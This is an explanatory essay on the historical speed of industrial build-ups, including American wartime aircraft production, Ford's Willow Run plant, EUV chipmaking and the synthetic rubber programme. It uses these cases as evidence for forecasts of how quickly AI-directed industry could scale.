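# How fast complex industry has been built, and what that suggests about the speed of AI self-improvement

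## The question and how industrial speed is measured

Building an industry means bringing together the factories, machines, workers and suppliers that a complex product needs, and then producing it in quantity. Countries have done this in a hurry many times, in wartime or to catch up with a richer rival, and historians have long studied how. In the last few years, people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in the same episodes. They ask how long it would take AI systems that could do the thinking of engineers, planners and managers to get the factories, robots, chips and electricity needed to put that thinking to use.

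The question matters because software can spread much faster than hardware. A developer that has trained an AI system can run millions of copies of it straight away, whereas the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them, as the research group Forethought points out in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Some ways AI might improve its successors need only existing chips, but others need new chips and power stations and so can go no faster than industry can build them.

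### Why forecasters turn to history

Nobody can measure how fast a fully automated economy grows, because nobody has built one. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, by Forethought's count. The closest example of full automation is near Mount Fuji, where robots made by the Japanese company FANUC have assembled other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001, as the business school IMD describes in *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But assembly is only part of the work, and the steel and chips still come from an economy that people run.

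In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) faced this lack of evidence when they modelled the future number of humanoid robots. Their equations separate robots made by human-run industry from robots that help make more robots. They could fit the human-run part to published market scenarios, but for robots that make robots they had to assume the simplest form of growth because no production data exist.

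One way round the problem is to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if machines supplied all the labour. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) does this using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. "Industrial explosion" is Forethought's name for rapid growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Binder grants that the factories and machines for this do not yet exist. Such a calculation needs checking, and the only evidence to check it against is how long real builders have taken in the past, including their late deliveries and redesigns.

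Forecasters most often cite the conversion of car factories to weapons production in the Second World War. In the scenario AI 2027, superintelligent AI systems repeat that conversion faster to make robots, and Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from the same precedent. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give a more detailed quantitative analysis, comparing output growth before and after several wartime shocks. They assume that human managers and engineers are in charge, so their figures are better read as a baseline than as a forecast of what AI would do.

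### Four measures of speed

Suppose a company has made a new kind of robot. The question of how long this took could mean any of four things, and the answers can differ by decades.

*Time to the first working unit* runs from the decision to start until one robot works, even if engineers build it by hand and at any cost. *Time to planned output* runs from the same decision until the factory produces at its intended rate. It includes the ramp-up, which is the period between the factory's first product and that rate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the gap between the two measures in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee described a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. He would expect another 10 to 20 years to pass between even a prototype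 with all the abilities of a human worker and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

*Doubling time* is the time in which output or capacity grows to twice its size. It follows from the yearly multiplier *m*, which is one year's output divided by the output of the year before. After *t* years of steady growth, output is *m* to the power *t* times what it was at the start. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

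doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *m*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Denain and Rivière put the multiplier for American fighter aircraft at 1.25 before wartime mobilization and 2.8 after it. For American and European artillery shells they find a rise from about 1.0 to 1.7 as a result of the war in Ukraine. The table converts these multipliers, and adds how long a thousandfold increase would take if the same rate could last.

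| Yearly multiplier | Example | Doubling time | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | US fighters before mobilization | about 37 months | about 31 years |
| 1.7 | US and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 16 months | about 13 years |
| 2.8 | US fighters after mobilization | about 8 months | just under 7 years |

The pre-war multiplier for shells, about 1.0, has no finite doubling time, because output was hardly growing at all.

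A short doubling time is easy to misread because it leaves out the wait before growth begins and the size of the starting base. Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027. They estimate that building capacity would take much of 2028, so the three years to the end of 2030 would contain only about two years of production at full speed. They also estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and were doubling output every six months, but they distrust the trend because output had been tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

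Sources also differ on what is doubling. Forethought counts the robots in the world, while Denain and Rivière count the robots made each year. Under steady exponential growth, both numbers double in the same time, but over a short period their doubling times can differ. For example, a country that owns 100 robots and makes 100 a year will double its stock in the first year without any growth in output.

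*Time to independence* runs until the maker no longer needs outside suppliers. Most firms never reach this point or want to, but it matters a good deal for a country under embargo. In January 2026 Cotra proposed a similar milestone for AI, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems with enough chips, power plants, mines and robots to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. Forethought expects that an array of factories would replicate collectively by making parts for one another's machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

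Independence from human labour is a matter of degree, and much of the disagreement is about the last few per cent of the work. In their debate, Cotra and Lee considered a world in which robots do nearly everything and people do only the few remaining tasks. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thought not, because the remaining tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile has one task that its robots cannot do, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

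### What takes the time

The designer Thomas Thwaites's attempt to copy a cheap toaster from raw materials shows where the delays come from. He took apart the original, which had 404 parts and about 17 metals and alloys, according to Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience*. Thwaites cut the list of materials to five, but the copy still took nine months and cost £1,187.54, compared with £3.99 for the original in a shop, Dezeen reports. When he plugged it in, the heating element overheated and melted, Thwaites wrote on his page for *The Toaster Project* (2010).

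Much of the difficulty came from *supply chain depth*, the number of layers of suppliers, tools and materials that must exist before anyone can make the final product. The grill needs iron, and making iron takes a furnace and ore from a mine. Thwaites had planned to use only pre-industrial tools but soon found that impossible. Any large factory depends on similar layers. A reader of Todd's essay objected that the factory itself rarely holds up production, and pointed to the firms around a big car plant that supply its motors, pumps and seats, and to the further tiers of suppliers behind them.

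Each layer adds work, but it lengthens the project only when one step has to wait for another. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and its length is the shortest time the project can take. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the toaster's iron takes six months from ore to grill, the plastic takes four, the mica takes two, and assembly then takes one more. With enough helpers, the job takes seven months. Speeding up the mica would not shorten it. Cutting the iron to three months would save only two months overall, because the plastic would then take the longest. For this reason, the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling advice, *Best Practice 6*, tells managers to watch near-critical paths. The same effect limits how much one brilliant improvement can speed up a large project, whether a person or an AI thinks of it.

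For his first attempt at smelting, Thwaites followed a fifteenth-century method, using a chimney pot, some hair-dryers and a leaf blower. The iron came out too impure. In a passage that Make reprinted in *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009), he said a few more tries would probably have worked. He had the written method but lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and never fully write down. But he then found a 2001 patent on smelting iron with microwaves and used that method instead, so other written knowledge gave him an alternative to getting the practice he lacked.

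Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists would take with them their knowledge of which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently able system could recover the rest by reading and trial and error.

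The *learning curve* describes how the cost or labour per unit falls as cumulative output grows. According to Todd, the cost of solar energy fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. At 20%, the cost after *n* doublings is 0.8 to the power *n* of the original, which is about half after three doublings and about a tenth after ten. Forethought gives a similar figure for the economy as a whole, with three doublings needed to halve the cost, and a range of one to ten for chemicals. Computer chips are an outlier, needing only a fifth of a doubling. These savings come only as units are made, so how soon costs fall depends on how fast factories can make them.

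### A short primer on chips

Chips come up often below because AI runs on them and because they are about the hardest thing anyone mass-produces. A chip begins as part of a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The chipmaker builds patterns of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on the wafer layer by layer, then saws it into separate chips. The process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide by the Dutch machine maker ASML.

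*Lithography* is the step that prints the patterns. A machine shines light through a mask, which carries the blueprint of one layer, and its optics shrink the image and focus it onto the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, according to ASML's *Lithography principles*. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Engineers name each generation of chip manufacturing, or *process generation*, by a size such as 7 nanometres (billionths of a metre), but the size is nominal. The machines that print key layers of "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm" chips have a resolution of 13 nanometres, according to the product text in eTesters' *EUV Lithography Systems*.

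Those machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the process is called *EUV lithography*. ASML is the only company that sells production-ready models, as Silicon Canals notes. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the machine has to work in a vacuum. It produces the light by hitting 50,000 tiny droplets of tin per second with a laser, twice each.

*Making EUV*, a history of the EUV machine that Hofman (2022) wrote for ASML, shows how much the four measures can differ. ASML began its EUV programme in 1997 and shipped the first prototypes to two research centres nine years later, in 2006. Jos Benschop, who started the programme, had once predicted volume production for that year, but the first commercial product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. By 2022 ASML was trying to raise output from 40 machines a year to about 60. If that took one year,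 the multiplier would be 1.5 and the doubling time about 21 months. Getting suppliers to expand was harder than adding floor space and staff. ASML never sought independence, and it buys its mirrors and lasers from German firms and other critical parts in the United States.

A chip factory can have all its machines running and still fall far short of its planned output, because many of its chips do not work. *Yield* is the share of chips that work. Making a chip takes so many steps that small faults compound. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, only about 37% would survive. Cutting the fault rate to one in 10,000 would raise the yield to about 90%. Engineers spend much of the ramp-up finding these faults, and they may wait months to see how a change to an early step affects a finished chip.

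### Converting, copying and creating

How long an industry takes to build also depends on what its builders have at the start. In a conversion, like that of the wartime car makers, they already have buildings, workers and suppliers, and they change what these produce. Builders who copy have a working example to take apart. They know that the thing can exist and can find out its materials and dimensions, but they still have to work out much of how to make it, as Thwaites found when he tried to copy a toaster.

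Creating an industry with no earlier example to copy adds a different kind of delay, because the builders do not know which approach will work and may spend years on one that fails. When ASML committed to EUV, printing with beams of electrons or ions also looked viable, and Hofman calls the choice an educated bet.

Real projects mix the three. A converted plant may make a product that another firm spent years developing, and a copied machine may need a material that nobody in the country knows how to produce. An AI-directed build-up would probably mix them too. Car plants might well convert to robots, as Todd and AI 2027 suppose. But if Lee is right that today's robots lack anything close to a human hand, somebody first has to create one, and the speed of wartime conversion is poor evidence of how long that would take. A country or an AI without access to ASML's machines would have to copy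 both the machines and the layers of suppliers behind them.

The historical cases in the following sections cover all three kinds of task, from American aircraft in 1939 to drones and artillery shells since 2022. These cases have good records and most of them succeeded, so they are a biased sample of what governments and firms have tried to build quickly.

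## American aircraft production, 1939 to 1944

The wartime conversion that forecasters cite most often was largely to aircraft production. In 1938 American firms built 900 military planes, and the whole industry employed about 36,000 people, slightly fewer than worked in knitted hosiery (Johnstone, *Second Source Manufacturing*, 2023). In 1944 the industry built more than 96,000 planes. Car makers did much of this work, but mostly as suppliers of engines and parts. Ford set out to mass-produce whole bombers and found this much harder than it expected.

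### From foreign orders to the peak of 1944

The expansion began with foreign orders. In June 1938 Britain ordered 200 Hudson bombers from Lockheed, the largest order any American aircraft firm received between the wars. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 planes and put about $72 million into American aircraft factories, which may have brought the later expansion forward by a year.

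In May 1940, as German armies overran western Europe, President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to make at least 50,000 planes a year. Orders then almost stopped, because Congress was still debating limits on profits and the tax treatment of new factories. A hundred days later, the government had ordered just 343 aircraft. Firms could not finance such an expansion themselves and banks were reluctant to lend for it, so the government paid for most of the new plants and leased them to the companies. By the end of the war, it owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, part of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, attributes much of the programme's success to the capacity this funding added in 1940 and 1941, before the country was at war.

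The table uses yearly totals from *The Production Record*, another chapter of that history. The multipliers and doubling times are for airframe weight, including spare parts, because a heavy bomber takes far more work to build than a trainer.

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million lb) | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | about 6,000 | 25 | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 3.7 | about 6 months |
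| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 3.5 | about 7 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 2.4 | about 9 months |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 1.45 | about 22 months |

From 1939 to 1944, aircraft output by weight rose about 64-fold, which is six doublings, or one every ten months on average. Growth was much faster than this at first, when output was small, and much slower at the end. The slowdown in 1944 was partly deliberate. Production peaked at 9,113 planes in March and then fell as the armed forces cut their requirements.

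More workers and floor space account for only part of the increase. Between 1940 and 1944, output by weight grew 45-fold, while the workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold and floor space perhaps twelvefold. Output per worker therefore nearly tripled. At the end of 1943, the industry and its subcontractors employed almost 2.1 million people.

These figures don't include design time. *The Production Record* lists how long twelve major combat types took from the start of design to delivery of the 500th plane. Types begun before 1939 took about four and a quarter years on average, leaving out the B-17 bomber, which had waited years for a large order. Types begun later took about three years, and the quickest, the P-51 fighter, took two. Wartime urgency seems to have saved about 15 months, but designers had already started on ten of the twelve types by June 1940, and the rapid growth of the next three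 years depended on that earlier work.

### Ford's Willow Run

Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, is the best-known example of a slow ramp-up. Ford's head of production, Charles Sorensen, had visited the San Diego plant of Consolidated, which designed the B-24 bomber. Workers there fitted each plane together by hand, "as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes", on an outdoor steel frame that changed shape in the heat. Johnstone writes that Sorensen sketched a factory overnight that would build a bomber every hour.

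Workers began clearing the land in March 1941 (*How Detroit Went from Motor City to the Arsenal of Democracy*, Smithsonian magazine). The first bomber came out within 14 months of groundbreaking, according to The Washtenaw Voice (2021). Other sources date it to August or September 1942, perhaps because they count a different stage of completion. The plant finished only 56 planes in 1942, then 31 in January 1943 and 190 that June (Sherman, *Belleville Area Independent*). By March 1944 it was making more than 400 a month.

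Whether that amounted to a bomber an hour depends on how the hours are counted. Over all 720 hours of a 30-day month, 400 bombers is one every 1.8 hours. Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned* puts the March 1944 rate at 14 a day, which would be nearly one an hour over two eight-hour shifts. Johnstone considers the target missed, while The Washtenaw Voice says that Ford reached it two years after the first bomber. Either way, the factory took at least three years from groundbreaking to get near the planned rate, and it was already producing for about two of those years.

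Much of the delay came from Consolidated's drawings of parts, which did not always match its full-size templates. Skilled workers in San Diego had sorted out the differences as they built each plane, but Ford's newly hired workers lacked this tacit knowledge. Ford had to redo 30,000 drawings before it could rely on them.

Ford had also chosen *hard tooling*, equipment made for one particular part, which lets unskilled people turn out identical pieces quickly. Sherman writes that one 70-foot fixture at Willow Run carried out nearly 100 operations on the centre of the wing within hours, where Consolidated had needed 19 days and 10,000 hours of labour. But if the part changes, the tool may be useless. Ford built 21,000 jigs and fixtures (devices that hold a part in place or guide the tool) and used only 11,000 of them, because errors in the drawings and later design changes had made the rest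 unusable. The Army made eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and more after the factory opened.

Manufacturers asked the Army to freeze its designs, but crews in combat kept finding faults and needing new equipment. As a compromise, factories built a standard model and sent the finished planes to modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Many of Willow Run's bombers went straight from the production line to another site for updates. The monthly production totals therefore overstate how many planes were ready for combat, and they don't account for the labour of modifying them.

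Finding and keeping workers was difficult too. Planners had assumed people would commute to Willow Run, so there was too little housing nearby, and in August 1942 the state police evicted workers who were camping close to the plant. Turnover was high across the industry. According to *The Production Record*, aircraft firms had to hire 1,900 people in 1941 for every 1,000 they added to their workforce, and 2,100 in 1942. The same chapter says Ford got into production later than most airframe makers and needed more help from them than it had sought.

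Johnstone used wartime labour records to measure how much a new factory gained from the experience of the factory that first made the same plane. *Learning loss* is the share of the first factory's labour savings that the new factory starts without. In an invented example, the first factory has cut the work per plane from 100,000 hours to 40,000. If the new factory's first plane takes 52,000 hours, the learning loss is 12,000 of the 60,000 hours saved, or 20%.

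Ford's learning loss was more than 100%, so it began with more labour per pound of aircraft than Consolidated had needed for its first B-24. Consolidated's new plant at Fort Worth lost only 3%, because managers and engineers moved there from San Diego. The two other companies that made Boeing's B-17 lost 12% and 2%. They shared drawings, schedules and production lessons with Boeing through a joint committee. The average for nine such wartime plants was 36%. Johnstone found a similar average, 37%, in a small set of aircraft components from the past 30 years, so better design software has not obviously eliminated these losses.

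Ford's Willow Run plant eventually made the B-24 with less labour per pound than any other plant, but by then it was producing more bombers than the air force could absorb. The plane was an existing design, but Ford was creating a new way to make it, which slowed the start and made the factory more efficient in the end. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that car plants could quickly convert to making robots.

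### Which shortages held up production

A shortage of machine tools (the lathes, grinders and milling machines that shape metal parts) seriously limited aircraft production from 1940 to 1942. The Martin company's plant at Omaha was due to have all its tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half. In the spring of 1941 four engine makers, including Ford, were behind on deliveries because they lacked tools, and the late engines delayed finished aircraft.

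American firms made machine tools worth $450 million in 1940, about three times the normal amount, and $775 million in 1941, according to Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*. The industry expected to reach $1.5 billion in 1942. The value of output therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 in 1941 and was expected to grow by a factor of 1.9 in 1942, equivalent to doubling in about 15 and 13 months. If prices rose, real growth was slower.

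Aircraft output was doubling about twice as fast as machine tool output in those years. This was possible because a machine tool lasts for years, so each year's production adds to the number already in use. The country could also move tools from one use to another. Exports normally took 20–25% of machine tool production, but Time reported a best guess of close to 50% around 1940. In October 1940 the Air Corps asked the government to stop exporting tools that aircraft factories could use. The government agreed only in part because it did not want to cut off Britain, and later the Soviet Union. After Pearl Harbor it set up a pool of common tools and assigned them to manufacturers, and by the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed.

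Tools also took a long time to affect the fighting. In 1942 Time estimated that most weapons then in use were six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941 with tools ordered late in 1940. The growth of machine-tool output may be a better guide to how fast factories could build more factories than the growth of aircraft output, because machine tools help to make more machine tools.

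Aluminium was short from early in the expansion and became one of the main problems as the supply of tools improved. In 1940 the United States had only one producer, and the government's early estimates of demand were far too low. Even when there was enough metal in total, there could be too little in the forms aircraft needed, such as forgings and high-strength sheet. Some firms made this worse by hoarding. In March 1942 a senior War Department official said that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if it could get the aluminium. War Production Board officials answered such complaints by blaming poor ordering and stock control. Both sides were probably partly right, because the shortage eased after mid-1943 with the help of both better fabrication methods and a new system for allocating steel, copper and aluminium.

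Engine output rose from fewer than 16,000 in 1940 to about 257,000 in 1944. Of the two leading engine makers, Wright preferred to expand through its own branch plants, while Pratt & Whitney licensed its designs to other companies, mainly car firms. These licensees built about two-thirds of the 394,000 engines that Pratt & Whitney and its partners delivered. *The Production Record* concludes that licensing was the more effective way to raise output. This looks like a counterexample to Willow Run, although Ford had to replace most of its tooling to build the engines as well.

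Labour became the main worry in late 1943. Assembly lines had let firms hire unskilled workers, so finding enough recruits was never a serious problem. Skilled technicians and supervisors were harder to find, and the military kept drafting them. Good managers were scarce throughout. The five largest airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to one study quoted in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management teams was one of the main limits on the speed of the whole expansion. The lack of managers is perhaps the wartime shortage that capable AI would most directly relieve.

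### How factories became more productive

Boeing's main B-17 factory in Seattle is useful for studying the causes because it made little else and kept detailed records. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, found that the average direct labour per plane fell from 142,837 hours for planes delivered in September 1941 to 15,316 hours for those delivered in August 1944. A standard learning curve fits the data fairly well, with labour per plane falling by about 28% for each doubling of cumulative output. But the curve's errors are systematic, which suggests that it leaves something out.

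Boeing's factory was designed for 75 bombers a month but made 362 in March 1944. Mishina considered several explanations for the increase. A bigger factory doesn't explain it, since Boeing had most of the buildings and tools in place by May 1942. Neither does a larger or more skilled workforce. The number of workers peaked in February 1942, and many experienced men then enlisted or became supervisors, leaving newcomers to do most of the work. The plane itself became, if anything, more complicated.

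The average time each plane spent in the building fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. The number of planes in progress equals monthly output multiplied by the months each plane spends inside, so this change alone would let the same floor handle about three times the output. Mishina credits the production system. A Boeing manager at the time thought more uniform parts had helped a great deal, because assembly workers spent less time reworking them.

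Costs may also fall over time for reasons that have little to do with a factory's own experience. In peacetime it is hard to separate the two, because experience and time usually increase together. In the war, orders surged and then fell with the needs of the battlefield, which makes it easier. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered 152 series on labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, the early and late costs of 523 military products, and ten indices of contract prices. They model the cost of a unit, *c*, as

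*c* = *c*₀ × *Z*^(−*b*) × *e*^(−*at*)

where *c*₀ is a constant, *Z* is cumulative output and *t* is time. The sizes of *b* and *a* show how much cost falls with experience and with time. On average the two contributed about equally to the fall in costs, though there were large differences between products.

This partly conflicts with Mishina, who rejected cumulative output as the cause and found that productivity at Boeing stopped improving when production slowed. Lafond and colleagues say this pattern does not hold across their data. For example, labour per unit on a Ford armoured car kept falling after monthly output dropped sharply. Their data cover far more products, but Mishina studied one in far more detail, so factories probably differ in how they learn.

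If costs fall with time as well as with experience, squeezing production into a shorter period gives up some of the savings. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 10% and each passing year cuts them by another 10%. Ten doublings would reduce costs to about 12% of their starting level if they took ten years, but only to about 28% if they took two. The yearly reduction represents improvements from outside the product's own production, such as ideas from other industries, so it could speed up if those ideas came faster.

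The government also tended to give orders to factories it expected to perform well, so a link between large orders and high productivity might show only that officials chose good factories. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, avoids this problem by using changes in strategy. When the Army wanted more bombers, for example, orders rose at bomber plants in general. Ilzetzki therefore predicts demand at each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft on all other lines. That output should not depend on how well the line in question was doing.

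Ilzetzki (2023), an earlier version of the paper with data on 61 plants and 204 production lines, estimates that 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of 1% within a year. This growth was 60–100% higher in plants that were using their equipment or workers most heavily at the start of the war. Those plants were more likely to adopt new production methods, sent more work to outside suppliers, and did better at limiting absenteeism. A shortage of capacity could therefore push a plant to make improvements that it would not otherwise have made.

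At the end of 1942, the median airframe plant was still working about 52% of the hours it would have worked if fully staffed around the clock. Enough workers to fill the other shifts, whether people or robots, could have nearly doubled the hours without a new factory.

### Why manufacturing as a whole became less productive

*The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports that total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) fell by 3.7% a year in American manufacturing from 1941 to 1944, or about 11% over the three years. This seems hard to reconcile with the evidence above.

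Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. A factory might make $100 worth of cars with a certain amount of labour and equipment, then switch to bombers and at first produce only $50 worth with the same inputs. After two years of learning, it might produce $80 worth. Its productivity would then be 60% higher than when it started making bombers, but 20% lower than in its last year of making cars. These numbers are invented, but much of American industry went through something like this at the same time.

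Field, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), says that productivity fell sharply in 1942 as factories replaced their machinery and people took up unfamiliar work. It recovered somewhat in 1943 as people learned the work, but fell again in 1944 after another round of major product changes. Shortages and hoarding also left factories waiting for materials.

The studies also compare different things. Field's figures cover all of manufacturing, including civilian firms that could get little new equipment during the war. Ilzetzki compares production lines with one another in the same month, so a loss that affected all of them equally would not show up in the estimates.

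Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, accepts that aircraft and ship builders learned quickly but argues that their gains did not spread to the rest of the economy. The size of the overall decline is less certain. For 1941 to 1948, the 2018 paper puts it at 0.55% a year and the 2023 paper at 1.4%.

The aircraft industry could grow so fast despite this inefficiency because it started small and could draw on a much larger economy. Before the war, the country's annual aircraft output was worth only 3.5% as much as its car output. An automated economy trying to expand all its industries at once would have no larger economy to draw on. American output as a whole grew much more slowly than aircraft output.

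Mass production of planes and tanks relied on single-purpose tools, most of which manufacturers scrapped when they returned to civilian work. Robot factories built the same way could expand quickly while the design stayed the same, but switching to a better robot might require replacing many of the tools.

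## Synthetic rubber and the Manhattan Project

The aircraft programme expanded an industry that already had designs, factories and customers. During the same war, the United States built two other industries that started with almost no production. One made synthetic rubber, mostly for tyres, and the other, the Manhattan Project, made the material for the first atomic bombs. Both went from a firm decision to large-scale production in two and a half to three years. They drew heavily on existing knowledge and companies, so neither was built entirely from nothing.

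### How the country ran short of rubber

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon held nearly all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. This cut off 97% of American supplies, according to Field's *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (2026). The American stockpile peaked that April at about 634,000 long tons (2,240 pounds each), less than the country had used in 1941.

In August President Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and MIT, James Conant and Karl Compton, to investigate. A month later their *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch 1942) warned that military and export needs alone would use up the natural rubber before the end of the next summer. They called for nationwide petrol rationing and a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit to save tyres, which the country's 27 million cars were wearing out eight times faster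 than they were being replaced. They judged that an industry of the size required would normally take a dozen years to build, and the country needed it within two years of Pearl Harbor. They did not explain the dozen-year figure, so it is weak evidence of how much time the emergency saved.

The government had already wasted more than a year. By November 1940 it had a plan for a synthetic rubber industry, based on a proposal from Standard Oil of New Jersey. Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies, cancelled it in February 1941 because he did not want to pay for expensive plants unless there was an extraordinary emergency. In March he offered money for four small demonstration plants, but these covered only the last chemical step. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a plant for butadiene, the ingredient planners expected to be hardest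 to get.

Spending on rubber would have achieved more before the war. Field estimates that buying and storing enough natural rubber to replace all the synthetic rubber produced during the war would have cost about $780 million. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about $2.2 billion. After Singapore fell, nobody could buy that much natural rubber at any price. Spending on guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, also came too late. Major Dwight Eisenhower recommended subsidising 400,000 acres of it in 1930, but Congress did not fund a planting programme until March 1942. Guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed up most of the crop before it could yield much.

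### What chemists and companies already knew

By some measures, the synthetic rubber industry did not start from zero. The chemical company DuPont announced its own synthetic rubber, later called neoprene, in 1931 (Holliman, *Synthetic Rubber*, 1943). The Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber for more than ten years. The German chemical firm I.G. Farben had developed Buna S, a general-purpose rubber suitable for tyres, and was producing it in quantity before the war. Standard Oil claimed the American rights to Buna S through a patent exchange with I.G. Farben, and the tyre makers Goodrich and Goodyear had experimented with their own rubbers.

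Buna S is roughly three parts butadiene to one part styrene. American firms already made styrene commercially, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so they had little experience making it and no existing output to divert. The chemistry was already known, but the United States had to create an industry to supply butadiene.

The knowledge was also scattered among rival companies. In December 1941 Standard Oil and the four largest rubber firms agreed to share their patents and technical information on Buna S, and the government later brought in other companies. A commemorative plaque in Akron, reproduced in HMDB's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*, praises the companies' "unique spirit of technical cooperation". But TIME's *The Die Is Cast*, published at the time, reported that the chemical companies did not want to share secrets with the oil companies, and that small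 rubber firms thought the four big ones were taking over their part of the programme.

Conant and colleagues found that officials also slowed the exchange of information. An agreement of July 1942 allowed only one government agency to tell other firms how to compound Buna S (mix it with the other ingredients of a tyre), and the agency withheld the information for about six weeks. Officials had also failed to take up a Soviet offer, made that February, to exchange men and information. Conant and colleagues thought it conceivable that, if officials had accepted, plants using the Soviet process could have been well on the way to completion by September.

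Comparing the German and American programmes, Streb found that the patent-sharing agreement also led American firms to hold back their more advanced inventions. I.G. Farben, which sold at fixed prices, improved its efficiency more than American firms whose contracts covered their costs. The American arrangements probably helped spread known methods quickly but gave companies less reason to develop better ones. That may have been worthwhile in an emergency lasting three or four years.

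### The late link between feedstock and tyre

Making a tyre from Buna S required several separate factories. One plant turned alcohol or petroleum into butadiene, and another made styrene. A third combined the two into rubber, a step called polymerization. Tyre factories then mixed this rubber with natural rubber and carbon black, a fine soot that makes rubber more durable, before shaping and curing it. In September 1942 butadiene lagged behind both styrene and polymerization, so any further delay in butadiene would reduce the output of rubber.

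Standard Oil's original plan had relied entirely on petroleum. Econlib sets out a good case for alcohol, since distillers had spare capacity and firms elsewhere had used the process for years. Alcohol was also unlikely to compete with aviation fuel for materials. One argument against it was the alcohol shortage that officials expected in late 1941. By the spring of 1942 they expected a surplus, and they gave alcohol a larger part in the programme. Even so, the plans the committee reviewed assigned it only about a third of butadiene capacity.

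The programme made its first butadiene and rubber in May 1942, TIME reported, but output was still far below the planned level. The first big butadiene plant was not complete until April 1943. All three large alcohol plants opened that year and produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944 and produced less than theirs. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied about three-quarters of all the butadiene.

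Field concludes that relying on alcohol from the start would have been faster and cheaper, and blames Standard Oil's commercial interests for the emphasis on petroleum. The production figures support the claim about speed. But petroleum was the cheaper feedstock in the long run, and explosives factories also needed alcohol. According to Woomer, the government closed the alcohol-based plant at Institute, West Virginia, after the war, and Union Carbide converted it to make other chemicals. Using two feedstocks also had some value in 1942, because nobody had operated either kind of plant at the planned scale.

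By the time the committee reported, several companies were urging the government to switch to what they called "quick butadiene", made by converting refinery equipment that stood idle because people were buying less petrol. It was supposed to be in production in six months. Conant and colleagues recommended it only as an addition to the planned plants. They expected better processes to appear, perhaps before much of the planned rubber existed, but advised the government to keep building the plants it had chosen, since every substitution would have restarted part of the work.

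The table shows how output grew. The 1941 figure comes from American Affairs. The later figures cover only Buna S and come from PSLC, a teaching site.

| Year | Output (tons) | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 230 | – | – |
| 1942 | 3,721 | 16 | about 3 months |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 | about 2 months |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 | about 6 months |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.13 | almost 6 years |

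The 230-ton figure evidently excludes neoprene, which a private plant with a capacity of 9,000 tons a year was making by 1942. American Affairs also gives a total of more than a million tons for 1945, which is too high for Buna S alone.

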